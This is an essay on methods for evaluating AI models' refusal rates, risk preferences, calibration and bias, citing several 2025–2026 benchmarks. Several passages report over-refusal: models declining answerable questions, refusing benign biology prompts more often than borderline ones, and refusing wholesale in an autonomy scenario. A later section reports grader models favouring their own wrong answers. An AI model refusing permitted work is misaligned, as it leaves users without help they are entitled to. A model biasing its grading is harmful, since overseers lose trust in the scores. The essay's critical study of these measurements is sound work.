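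If helping with a harmful request is 9 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the agent should refuse any request that is more than 10% likely to be harmful. It will then correctly refuse requests that are 85% likely to be harmless. On a benchmark made up of only the harmless requests among these, its refusal rate would be 100%, which evaluators would probably call severe over-refusal.

The probability of harm also depends on how many harmful requests the agent expects. Suppose it judges requests by how suspicious they look, and that harmful requests look more suspicious than harmless ones by two standard deviations on average. With the same 9-to-1 costs, the best policy when 1% of requests are harmful is very different from the best policy when half of them are:

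| | Best policy if 1% are harmful | Best policy if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 42% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.4% | 54% |
| Cost per 1,000 requests if 1% are harmful | 66 | 535 |
| Cost per 1,000 requests if 50% are harmful | 2,610 | 350 |

One refusal of a harmless request counts as one unit of loss. A model that suited its real users perfectly would look reckless on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, because its loss there would be more than seven times the lowest possible. If a developer tuned the model to do well on that test, its loss in real use would be about eight times as high. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately and weighting them by the shares expected in real use. This works as long as the model doesn't adjust its own policy to the test.

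The two rates also show whether models differ in skill or only in caution. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, signal detection theory defines

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds apart, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses c to show the effect its title describes. A blank image contains no information about whether a request is harmful, so an ideal reasoner's threshold wouldn't move.

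The same formulas apply to questions that a model should decline because the documents it was given don't answer them. On one such test, *RefusalBench* (2025), GPT-4o declined 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and failed to decline 4.3% of those it should have declined. For o4-mini the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. *RefusalBench* describes GPT-4o as refusing 14.6 times more often than necessary, but 14.6 is only the ratio of its two error rates. The models were fairly close in their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, with a d′ of 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini. They differed mainly in how readily they declined, with a c of −1.0 for GPT-4o and about 0.1 for o4-mini. Whether GPT-4o was too cautious depends on how much worse a made-up answer is than no answer.

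An unrelated benchmark of the same name, *RefusalBench* (2026), tests models on biological research prompts. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. Such refusals would seriously inconvenience biologists, but they don't prove that the models weighed the risks badly. If helping someone build a biological weapon is 10,000 times as bad as turning away a researcher, an ideal reasoner should refuse whenever the chance of that harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

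The benchmark also found that GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is harder to excuse. An ideal reasoner should refuse more often as the risk rises, regardless of how it weighs needless refusals against harmful answers. Unless the benign prompts looked more dangerous, GPT-5.5 was reacting to something other than risk.

Before attributing refusals to a model's judgment, the evaluator should also check what produced them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that users of Claude Opus 5 would get no help with 23.6% of the harmless prompts in a set called OR-Bench-Hard. The provider's separate safety filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused only 6.2%. The grading method matters too. Across all the prompts in the study, a program that looks for phrases that typically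 open a refusal counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while a judge that assessed the outcomes counted 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the program counted too few refusals, 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%. Using the program would therefore have made the difference between the two models look almost three times as large as it was.

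## Testing for risk aversion

A lottery menu is a list of choices between a gamble and a safer option. In the simplest kind, the gamble stays the same and the safer option is a sure amount that rises from row to row. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected value, gambles when the sure amount is below the gamble's expected value and takes the sure amount when it is above. The sure amount at which an agent switches is its certainty equivalent. The agent's risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, which is how much it will give up on average to avoid the gamble. An agent that finds a sure $40 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100 has a risk premium of $10, or 20% of the gamble's $50 expected value.

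Ties in the menu and random errors can give a risk-neutral agent a positive risk premium, and for some goals a positive premium is the right answer. Evaluators still usually read a positive premium as risk aversion.

### Ties

For *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, researchers at Rethink Priorities gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which was a whole number of tokens from 5 to 15. They fitted a smooth curve to the share of sure choices and used the sure amount where it crossed 50% as the model's score. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference when the sure amount is also 10. Its score would be about 9.5 if it took the sure 10, about 10.5 if it gambled, and 10 if it tossed a coin.

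The researchers report a certainty equivalent of 9.49 for GPT-5.6 and call this perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10. The gap probably comes from how the model chose when the sure amount equaled the gamble's value. The researchers don't state a rule for such ties, but a risk-neutral model that always took the sure 10 would score about 9.50. The remaining 0.01 may come from the curve fitting.

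An evaluator who compares such a score with 10 could easily report a bias. In a related experiment with the same gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.02 to 9.98. Because the interval excludes 10, the model would count as significantly risk-averse, even though it may never have made a choice that a risk-neutral agent would reject. Repeating the questions wouldn't help, because the half-token difference comes from the size of the steps.

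Ties can also create differences between conditions, because a risk-neutral agent can score anything from 9.5 to 10.5 depending on what it chooses at the tie. Llama 4 Maverick scored 10.44 when it played for itself and 9.58 when it played for a person. The researchers interpret this as greater caution on the person's behalf, but Llama may have gambled at the tie in one condition and taken the sure 10 in the other. Ties can't explain Kimi K3's drop from 9.60 to 7.76. It must have turned down gambles that were worth more than the sure amount.

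The researchers don't always account for ties themselves. In another experiment, they rescaled certainty equivalents so that 0.5 meant risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 0.475 and 0.479, and the researchers described them as mildly risk-averse. But on a menu with 20 equal steps, a risk-neutral agent that took the sure amount at ties would score 0.475. The researchers don't report the number of steps in that experiment, so this explanation can't be confirmed, but the two models may well have been as neutral there as in the token game.

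Models seem to commonly take a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine chat-trained models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts, with stakes of up to £12. When the two options had the same expected value, most of the models gambled only 11% to 38% of the time. Five of the nine took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it was lower. An evaluator who looked only at the trials with equal expected values would have concluded that models were strongly risk-averse even though they otherwise followed expected value closely. Even a very slight aversion to risk would make an agent take the sure amount on every such trial, so these trials can't be used to measure how strong an aversion is.

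The simplest remedy is to leave out the tie. With sure amounts of 5.5, 6.5 and so on up to 14.5, a risk-neutral agent switches between 9.5 and 10.5, so its measured certainty equivalent is 10.

### Random errors that look like caution

In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a menu of choices that became a standard test of risk attitudes in people. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The score is the number of safe choices. A risk-neutral person makes four, because the safer option has the higher expected value only in the first four rows.

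Now suppose that this person picks the wrong option in each row with probability e. They will make 4 × (1 − e) safe choices in the first four rows and 6 × e in the others, for an average of

4 + 2e

Errors add safe choices on average because a safe choice is the mistake in more rows than a risky choice is. With an error rate of 20%, the average is 4.4 safe choices. Someone who tosses a coin in every row averages 5, which Holt and Laury classified as slightly risk-averse.

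This artifact had already misled researchers who studied people. Several experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. Ola Andersson and colleagues (2016) suspected that these people were only making more errors, so they gave a large sample of Danish adults two kinds of menus. People with lower ability seemed more risk-averse on menus where random errors look like caution, but less risk-averse on menus where errors look like a taste for risk. Andersson and colleagues concluded that cognitive ability was related to random choice, not to risk preferences.

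Weak language models also make more errors than strong ones, so on a Holt-Laury menu models could seem to become less cautious as they improved. An evaluator can check for this as Andersson and colleagues did, by adding a menu on which errors make a model look less cautious, since a model that really is cautious should look cautious on both.

The direction of the artifact depends on where the risk-neutral switching point lies in the menu. One of the eight menus in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) offered a 50% chance of $1,000 against sure amounts from $0 to $500 in steps of $10. The menu stops at the gamble's expected value, so a model cannot show risk-seeking preferences, and every error by a risk-neutral model looks like risk aversion. If an evaluator estimated the certainty equivalent by counting how many times the agent chose the gamble,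 a risk-neutral agent that erred in 10% of rows would seem to value this gamble at about $450.

Their other four menus with large prizes also have more rows below the expected value than above it, so errors tend to look like caution on all five. On the three menus with a $10 prize, errors look like risk-seeking when the chance of winning is 25% and like caution when it is 75%, and the two effects cancel out in the average. These calculations assume errors are equally likely in every row. If models err mainly when the options are nearly equal, as the noisy ideal reasoner does, the artifact will be smaller, except on the menu that ends at $500. Fish and colleagues also excluded models whose answers were too erratic.

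Rethink Priorities' token menu is almost balanced, with five sure amounts below the gamble's expected value and five above. Errors in 30% of the rows would move a risk-neutral agent's score only from 9.5 to about 9.7, toward that value.

### When caution serves the goal

An agent that makes no errors can still have good reason to accept a sure amount below a gamble's expected value. Economists often assume that the value of money to a person follows the logarithm of their total wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Fish and colleagues used one gamble with a 1% chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000. For someone with savings of $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the gamble's certainty equivalent is about $2,700. The sure amounts in the menu started at $10,000, so a model advising this person should have recommended the sure amount in every row. An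 evaluator who compared the model's answers with expected value would call the model extremely risk-averse.

The imaginary user asked for advice but didn't mention their savings. A model that assumed they had ordinary savings and recommended the sure amount gave better advice than one that multiplied $10 million by 1%.

A long run of bets can also make caution optimal, if each bet puts the winnings of earlier ones at stake. Suppose that every year an investment multiplies an investor's savings by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The expected value grows by 5% a year, but a good year and a bad year together multiply the savings by 0.9. An investor who kept everything in this investment would almost certainly end up with very little, because the high average comes from a few very lucky runs. Maximizing the average logarithm of wealth avoids this outcome. An agent that expects many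 small bets that don't build on each other has less reason to be cautious, because wins and losses tend to average out.

Even the expected value can depend on the goal. In a scenario from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure annual return and an investment that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade, with equal probability. The researchers take 7%, the average of the two rates, as the risk-neutral point. But over the decade, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, an average of $2.16, which would take a sure return of 8.0% a year to match. So a manager who cared only about the expected final size of the pension fund would still choose the risky investment over a sure 7.5%, and the benchmark would score this as risk-seeking.

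Claude Opus 5 often chose the sure return in this scenario, even when it was only 5%. Its stated reason was that the fund owes fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them. Avoiding a shortfall is a reasonable goal for a pension fund, and it can justify the choice. For example, if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the cube of the fund's size, a certain 5% is slightly better than the gamble.

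In another run, Opus 5 chose the risky fund over the same sure 5%. It calculated that even a far more cautious investor would value the fund at about 5.9% a year. That would be right if the fund's return were drawn again every year, but a single draw sets the return for the whole decade, so such an investor should prefer the sure 5%. The benchmark therefore scores a choice based on a mistake as risk-neutral and the defensible choice of the sure 5% as risk-averse.

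### Why wealth can't justify caution over small stakes

An ideal reasoner could make almost any single choice, given a suitable utility function, but a utility function that explains caution over small amounts implies absurd choices over large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down a 50:50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 however rich they were. If they care only about their total wealth, they must also turn down a 50:50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum, even billions.

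The first refusal implies that, to this person, the next $110 is worth no more than the last $100. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before it, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 91% (100/110) as much as a dollar at the bottom. The person would refuse the same bet if they were $210 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least another 9% over the next $210, and so on. By the time they are $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Nobody values money like that, so people who turn down small bets must have some other reason.

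Evaluators can use Rabin's argument to judge how risk premiums change with the stakes. Rethink Priorities gave six models gambles that paid half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The sure amounts offered as alternatives were spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart, so a model that took the sure amount whenever the two options tied would add only about 1 percentage point to its risk premium. The table compares the results with those of an agent that has $100,000 and logarithmic utility.

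| | Risk premium when the gamble is worth $10 | Risk premium when the gamble is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with logarithmic utility | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 4% or less | 4% or less |

Qwen and Llama come closest to an ideal reasoner who maximizes expected value, but someone with $100,000 who followed their advice would turn down a sure $9.5 million for an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. At the highest stakes, the answers from GPT-5.6, Gemini and Opus would suit this person better. Even Sonnet's 24% premium is defensible at those stakes, since an agent whose utility is minus one divided by its wealth would have a premium of 25%.

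Sonnet's caution at the lowest stakes is much harder to defend. A 10% premium means it values a sure $9 the same as an even chance of $5 or $15. An agent with logarithmic utility would do so only if its total wealth were $3. The prompt offered the money to the model itself and didn't say how much it already had, but almost no one it might choose for is that poor.

Rabin's argument is weaker when the prizes are tokens with no stated use, because 20 tokens don't correspond to any known amount of wealth. An agent could consistently ignore everything outside the game and value each additional token less than the last, though nothing in the prompt suggests that it should.

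### The move toward risk neutrality

The researchers used the token game to test 15 OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes. They asked about each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times and varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the model saw all the amounts together, and whether it explained its reasoning first. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models varied more; for example, GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano scored 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the level the researchers call neutral.

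GPT-4.1's score is too low to be an artifact of the menu. If it took the sure amount at ties, it scored 1.9 tokens below a risk-neutral agent that does the same, although comparing its score with 10 would suggest a gap of 2.4. Random errors on this menu would push the score up. GPT-5.1's result is less clear. It scored 0.2 tokens below a risk-neutral agent that takes the sure amount at ties, and 0.7 below one that tosses a coin.

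The researchers think newer models are more risk-neutral because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. The older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering or see all the amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

A second analysis suggests that failure to calculate wasn't the main problem in more realistic scenarios. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Eleven of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. The older models set aside the expected values because of the scenario more often than the newer ones did.

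An ideal reasoner would sometimes avoid the gamble too. In some scenarios, a low result would close a bridge or lead regulators to seize a bank, and models avoided the gamble however the prompt was worded. Expected value is the wrong standard there because the gamble's numbers leave out the harm of losing a bridge. Newer models were more likely to ignore the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Ignoring the scenario brings a model closer to neutral on the benchmark, but it could make the model a worse adviser on medical treatments or pensions.

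The same applies when a model chooses for someone else. In one condition, the researchers asked models to estimate what a person would want. People tend to be risk-averse, so a good estimate should be more cautious than a risk-neutral choice. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell from 9.10 when it played for itself to 7.98 when it played for a person, and GLM-5.2's fell from 9.50 to 8.34. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50, so it looks less biased when measured against expected value, but it may have been worse at estimating what the person would want.

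### Claude Opus 5

Among the leading models, Opus 5 departed furthest from expected value. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most of the other models were close to neutral in nearly all of them. It was most cautious about its own autonomy. In one scenario, it had to choose between a guaranteed number of decisions in every 100 that it could make without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus accepted a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which was worth 45 on average. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its mistakes. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because it wasn't trying to get as much autonomy as possible.

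The researchers' claim that Opus 5 is substantially more stable than the other models is harder to excuse, because their table shows the opposite. The table lists how much each model's certainty equivalent varied, so larger numbers mean less stability. The variation between repeated runs was 0.31 tokens for Opus and at most 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

Opus's score also changed by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. Choosing differently at the tie can change the score by up to one token, so the effect of order might be harmless. The 1.46-token change is too large to explain this way, and no goal or level of wealth can justify it, since the gamble and the sure amounts were the same in both versions.

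The researchers describe the newer Opus 5.5 as even more risk-averse because it often refused to answer, but refusing to choose isn't the same as choosing the sure amount. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did, so the wording seems to have triggered most of the refusals. The researchers attribute the refusals to a safety filter that returns no explanation, and they left the model out of their main analysis.

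### Twelve models choose a portfolio

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. The models had to choose between two annual investment portfolios with a single letter and without reasoning first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, in percent. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

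V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. They then estimated β, which is zero for an agent that cares only about expected return and higher for more cautious agents. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

Random error is unlikely to explain this. It adds safe choices in a Holt-Laury menu, but here β is the ratio between the weight a model gives to risk and the weight it gives to return, so noise that weakens both equally leaves β unchanged. Buchanan and Foster also showed every pair in both orders to remove the effect of position. As a check, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and their method recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046.

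The models did not maximize expected return, but few financial advisers would recommend that goal. An investor with logarithmic utility who puts all their savings into one of the portfolios has a β of about 0.005. By that standard, six of the 12 models were somewhat too bold, two were about right and four were too cautious. Given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and an 8% return with a standard deviation of 30%, an agent that maximizes expected return would pick the second portfolio, as would the two Qwen models. The other ten models and the investor with logarithmic utility would pick the first. The quadratic formula only approximates logarithmic utility, and is least accurate for the riskiest portfolios, so models with a β near 0.005 can't be sorted precisely.

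Changing the prompt's format changed some models' estimated risk aversion, which is a clearer fault. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same information more compactly, the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, so one of the most cautious models became nearly risk-neutral. Ministral's fell from 0.011 to 0.004. An ideal reasoner might have any of these values of β, but its value wouldn't change with the format.

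Other text in the prompt can also shift a model's attitude. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 scientific texts about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The more loss aversion a text reported in people, the more the models' own choices showed, even though the texts described it as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information in the text, so the models may have treated imitating the people described there as the task.

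### Do lottery scores predict a model's advice?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to leave a job or pay for retraining than to ask it to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Fish and colleagues tested whether risk scores predict the answers to such everyday questions. They gave 54 models from six companies the lottery menus, two psychological surveys about willingness to take risks, and more than 500 human-written dilemmas. Another AI model compared the advice they gave on the dilemmas and judged which was riskier.

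Models that described themselves in the surveys as more willing to take risks gave riskier advice. Their lottery scores did not predict how risky their advice was. Similarly, people's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, but their lottery choices did not.

One possible reason is that recent models treat a lottery menu as an arithmetic exercise. If most of them choose the option with the highest expected value, the remaining differences between their scores may come largely from ties, errors and the menu's layout, none of which would affect career advice. Another possible reason is that the dilemmas state no probabilities, so the model has to estimate how likely things are to go wrong and how much that would matter.

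An evaluator who wants to know how cautious a model's advice will be shouldn't rely on lotteries alone. The survey scores are a better predictor, but they don't show whether the advice is too cautious, because nobody knows how an ideal adviser would score. To find out whether it is, an evaluator could write dilemmas in which the user states the odds, their savings and what they want, and then calculate the best advice.

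## Deciding whether the correction changes the finding

After running the simulations, an evaluator has one observed score and, for each defensible ideal reasoner, a null score with a range. Comparing them leads to one of three verdicts:

- **No evidence of bias:** the observed score is inside the range for every ideal.
- **Bias:** the observed score is outside every range, on the same side. The size of the bias is the excess over the null.
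- **Conditional finding:** the verdict changes with the ideal.

Suppose a scripted user disagrees with a model on 200 questions. The evaluator thinks real users are right between 40% and 50% of the time when they disagree. If users are right 40% of the time, the simulated reasoner flips 20% of its answers, with a range of about 15% to 25%. If they are right 50% of the time, it flips 28%, with a range of 22% to 34%.

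| Model's flip rate | If users are right 40% of the time | If users are right 50% of the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Inside the range | Inside the range | No evidence of bias |
| 45% | 25 points above the null score | 17 points above the null score | Bias of 17 to 25 points |
| 31% | 11 points above the null score | Inside the range | Conditional finding |

The evaluator should use only ideal reasoners that they specified in advance and can justify with facts about users and tasks. Otherwise, anyone could keep adding ideal reasoners until every finding depended on which one was chosen.

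If there is no evidence of bias, the evaluator should report how large a bias the test could have detected. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) does this for a test that compares stereotype scores across languages on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 360 items per language, the test detected a planted shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70%, and 0.02 in 19%.

If the verdict is bias, the evaluator should report the raw score, the null scores and the excess, with a margin of error for the excess. The smallest excess is the safest headline figure, because the excess is at least that large under every ideal. The evaluator should also allow for the number of comparisons, because an unbiased model will fall outside a 95% range one time in 20. In an audit with 70 comparisons, that would produce three or four false alarms on average.

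For a conditional finding, the evaluator should name the assumption the finding depends on and, if possible, measure it. For the third row of the table, they could check a sample of real conversations to see how often users who disagree are right.

Some conditional findings depend on a choice of values that no measurement can settle. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares answers about men and women in three mostly male jobs with two norms. The Bayesian norm takes account of how many men do the job, while the egalitarian norm treats a man and a woman as equally likely to do it. Claude gave the egalitarian answer in all trials about butchers and 99% of those about construction workers, so its score on those jobs depends almost entirely on which norm is used. But it gave the Bayesian answer in 61% of trials about firefighters. GPT-4o gave the Bayesian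 answer in 44% of trials about construction workers and in none about firefighters. Neither norm justifies treating these jobs so differently, so the inconsistency is a fault in both models under either norm.

### Artifacts that more data won't remove

Some null scores shrink toward zero as a test gets larger. Kumar takes the average change in score over n items and then its absolute value. If nothing but chance is at work, the result is on average about

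σ × √(2 / (πn))

where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. With a σ of 0.20 and 360 items this is 0.008, and four times as many items would halve it. More items help here because Kumar averages before taking the absolute value. In the capital-letters example, the evaluator takes an absolute value for every question first, so only more samples per question help.

The same goes for the part of binned calibration error that *V-ECE* (2026) attributes to noise in the bins.

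Other artifacts stay the same size however much data the evaluator collects. In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) simulated a forecaster that always states the true probability, then scored it against labels made by rounding that probability to yes or no. Its calibration error was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. Rounding turned a 70% probability into a yes, so the forecaster looked 30 points underconfident. Evaluators can cause the same problem by replacing a split vote among human raters with the majority view. If seven in ten raters find a reply polite, a model that gives a 70% chance that a rater will find it polite is right, but it looks underconfident when scored against the majority label "polite".

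With more data, an evaluator who compares such a score with zero only becomes more certain of a bias that may not exist.

| Source of the artifact | Does it shrink with more data? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between two conditions | Yes | More samples per condition, or a signed score |
| Sparse bins | Yes | More answers per bin |
| Questions that earlier models failed | No | An unfiltered set of questions |
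| Looking only at wrong answers | No | Scoring all answers |
| Information that the model lacked | No | Adding it to the prompt |
| Ties in a lottery menu | No | Sure amounts that skip the tie |
| Labels rounded to yes or no | No | Keeping the split among raters |

An evaluator who isn't sure whether a null score comes from chance or from the test's design can rerun the simulation with four times as much data. A score that comes from chance will fall by about half, while one that comes from the design will hardly change.

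### How artifacts change rankings

An artifact that adds the same amount to every model's score doesn't change their ranking. But many artifacts depend on a model's accuracy, how widely its confidence varies, or how often its answers change, and these can put a better model below a worse one.

Two perfectly calibrated models can differ in their average confidence on wrong answers. If the first model's confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, it gets 75% of its answers right and has an average confidence of 67% on the wrong ones. If the second model's confidence is spread evenly from 80% to 100%, it gets 90% right and has an average confidence of 87% on the wrong ones. An evaluator who ranked them by confidence on wrong answers would call the more accurate model more overconfident, by 20 points. The evaluator should subtract each model's own null score, which leaves an excess of zero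 for both.

Chance can also hide part of an improvement in calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) simulated models with different degrees of calibration and found that chance inflates the measured error most for the best-calibrated ones. Suppose a bin contains 30 answers with 75% confidence. If the model's true accuracy on such questions is 60%, its measured error will average about 15 points, close to the true error, because chance raises the result about as often as it lowers it. If its true accuracy is 75%, chance alone produces the 6 points of measured error calculated earlier. A developer who removed all 15 points of miscalibration would therefore see the measured error fall by only about 9.

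### When to skip the simulation

Some findings don't need a simulation. An evaluator can send a model two versions of the same request and count how often its decision changes in each direction. An unbiased model's changes will split evenly on average, so a large imbalance over many requests is enough to show that the model treats the two versions differently.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. They sent each request once from an ordinary user and once from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. When a model refused only one of the two, it refused the agent 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the type of request. On requests that shifted no power, the figure was about 60%. Models are evidently more reluctant to help agents, especially with gaining power. These results don't settle whether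 they should be, and Martorell and colleagues note that one could defend such caution.

Serious violations of coherence don't need a simulation either. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They calculated how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. In one case, the model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Someone who staked a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third of a dollar against the combined one would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

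The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit is also a measure of how far the stated probabilities are from being coherent. To make them coherent, at least one has to change by at least that amount, and none has to change by more. For Mistral, at least one of the 14 probabilities per stock would have to move by about 20 percentage points on average, and no prior can justify that discrepancy.

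Rounding can't explain GPT-OSS's 0.2 points, since it could produce at most 0.005 points, but small random errors might, so it would still be worth simulating a noisy ideal reasoner for this model. The 0.2 points could also come from the way the model was asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that incoherent reports can come either from incoherent beliefs or from a method that fails to convey the beliefs accurately. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse.

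For calibration, a formal test can sometimes replace the simulation. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers one that limits false alarms even in small samples, although it may miss some real miscalibration. The test doesn't help with filtered questions, because an ideal reasoner could fail it on those too.

### Audits that subtract a baseline

Several audits published in 2026 subtract a baseline from their bias scores without simulating an ideal reasoner. The original finding held in some of them, but most of it disappeared in others.

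Martorell and colleagues also tested whether models favor users from some countries over others. They sent each request in two versions, swapping the nationalities of the user and of the person or group who would be affected. Since models might lean in opposite directions, the researchers scored each one by

|b − c| / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of requests that the model refused in only one version or only the other. This score is positive by chance, and more so for models whose decisions rarely change. An unbiased model with four changed decisions would average 0.375, while one with 100 would average 0.08. Without a correction, the steadier model would look almost five times as biased.

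After the researchers subtracted each model's chance value, an average excess of 0.14 remained for requests that set the US or its allies against China or its allies. They found no excess on requests that shifted no power, but this comparison was less sensitive because it used a third as many requests. For pairs of neutral countries, the score was −0.004, when it should have been zero. The bias therefore seems real but small in absolute terms, since average refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

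Kumar's audit confirmed only part of an apparent drop in bias outside English. Ten open models chose between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in English and in seven machine translations, with a score of 0.5 meaning no preference. Every model's average was lower in all seven translations than in English. To measure the effect of wording alone, Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back. This typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The drop for Spanish was no larger than that, at 0.007, but the drops for Korean, Swahili and Hindi were clearly larger, at 0.026 to 0.030. Of the 70 drops across models and languages, 28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

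Even the real drops don't show that the models are fairer in those languages. In most translations, the models' preferences on individual items were as strong as in English, but often for different items. Items' English scores correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. So the average may have moved toward neutral because strong preferences in opposite directions canceled out.

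In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared changes in a patient's gender with harmless changes in wording. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The difference was not statistically significant.

They then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. The new study compared each change with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text, since larger rewordings change more answers. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those involved gender. All five were for adding expressive language to the prompts of a small Llama model.

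Repeating the same prompt would not have been a sufficient control. The effect exceeded the variation between repeated answers in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

The method can detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the small model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers. But the medical study had only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. They therefore warn that a negative result means only that they couldn't distinguish the swap's effect from a paraphrase's.

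Comparing flip rates can also miss a bias that always goes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues asked models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the subject from a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. This shift was rarely large enough to change the answer, but it was highly significant, and the bias remained after the correction.

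### Graders that prefer their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and several studies have found that graders favor their own. One innocent explanation is that their answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this was the main reason strong models preferred their own answers, but also that strong models preferred themselves more often when they were wrong.

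A study that looks only at a grader's wrong answers selects questions the grader finds hard, where its votes may be almost random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They recorded how likely a grader was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

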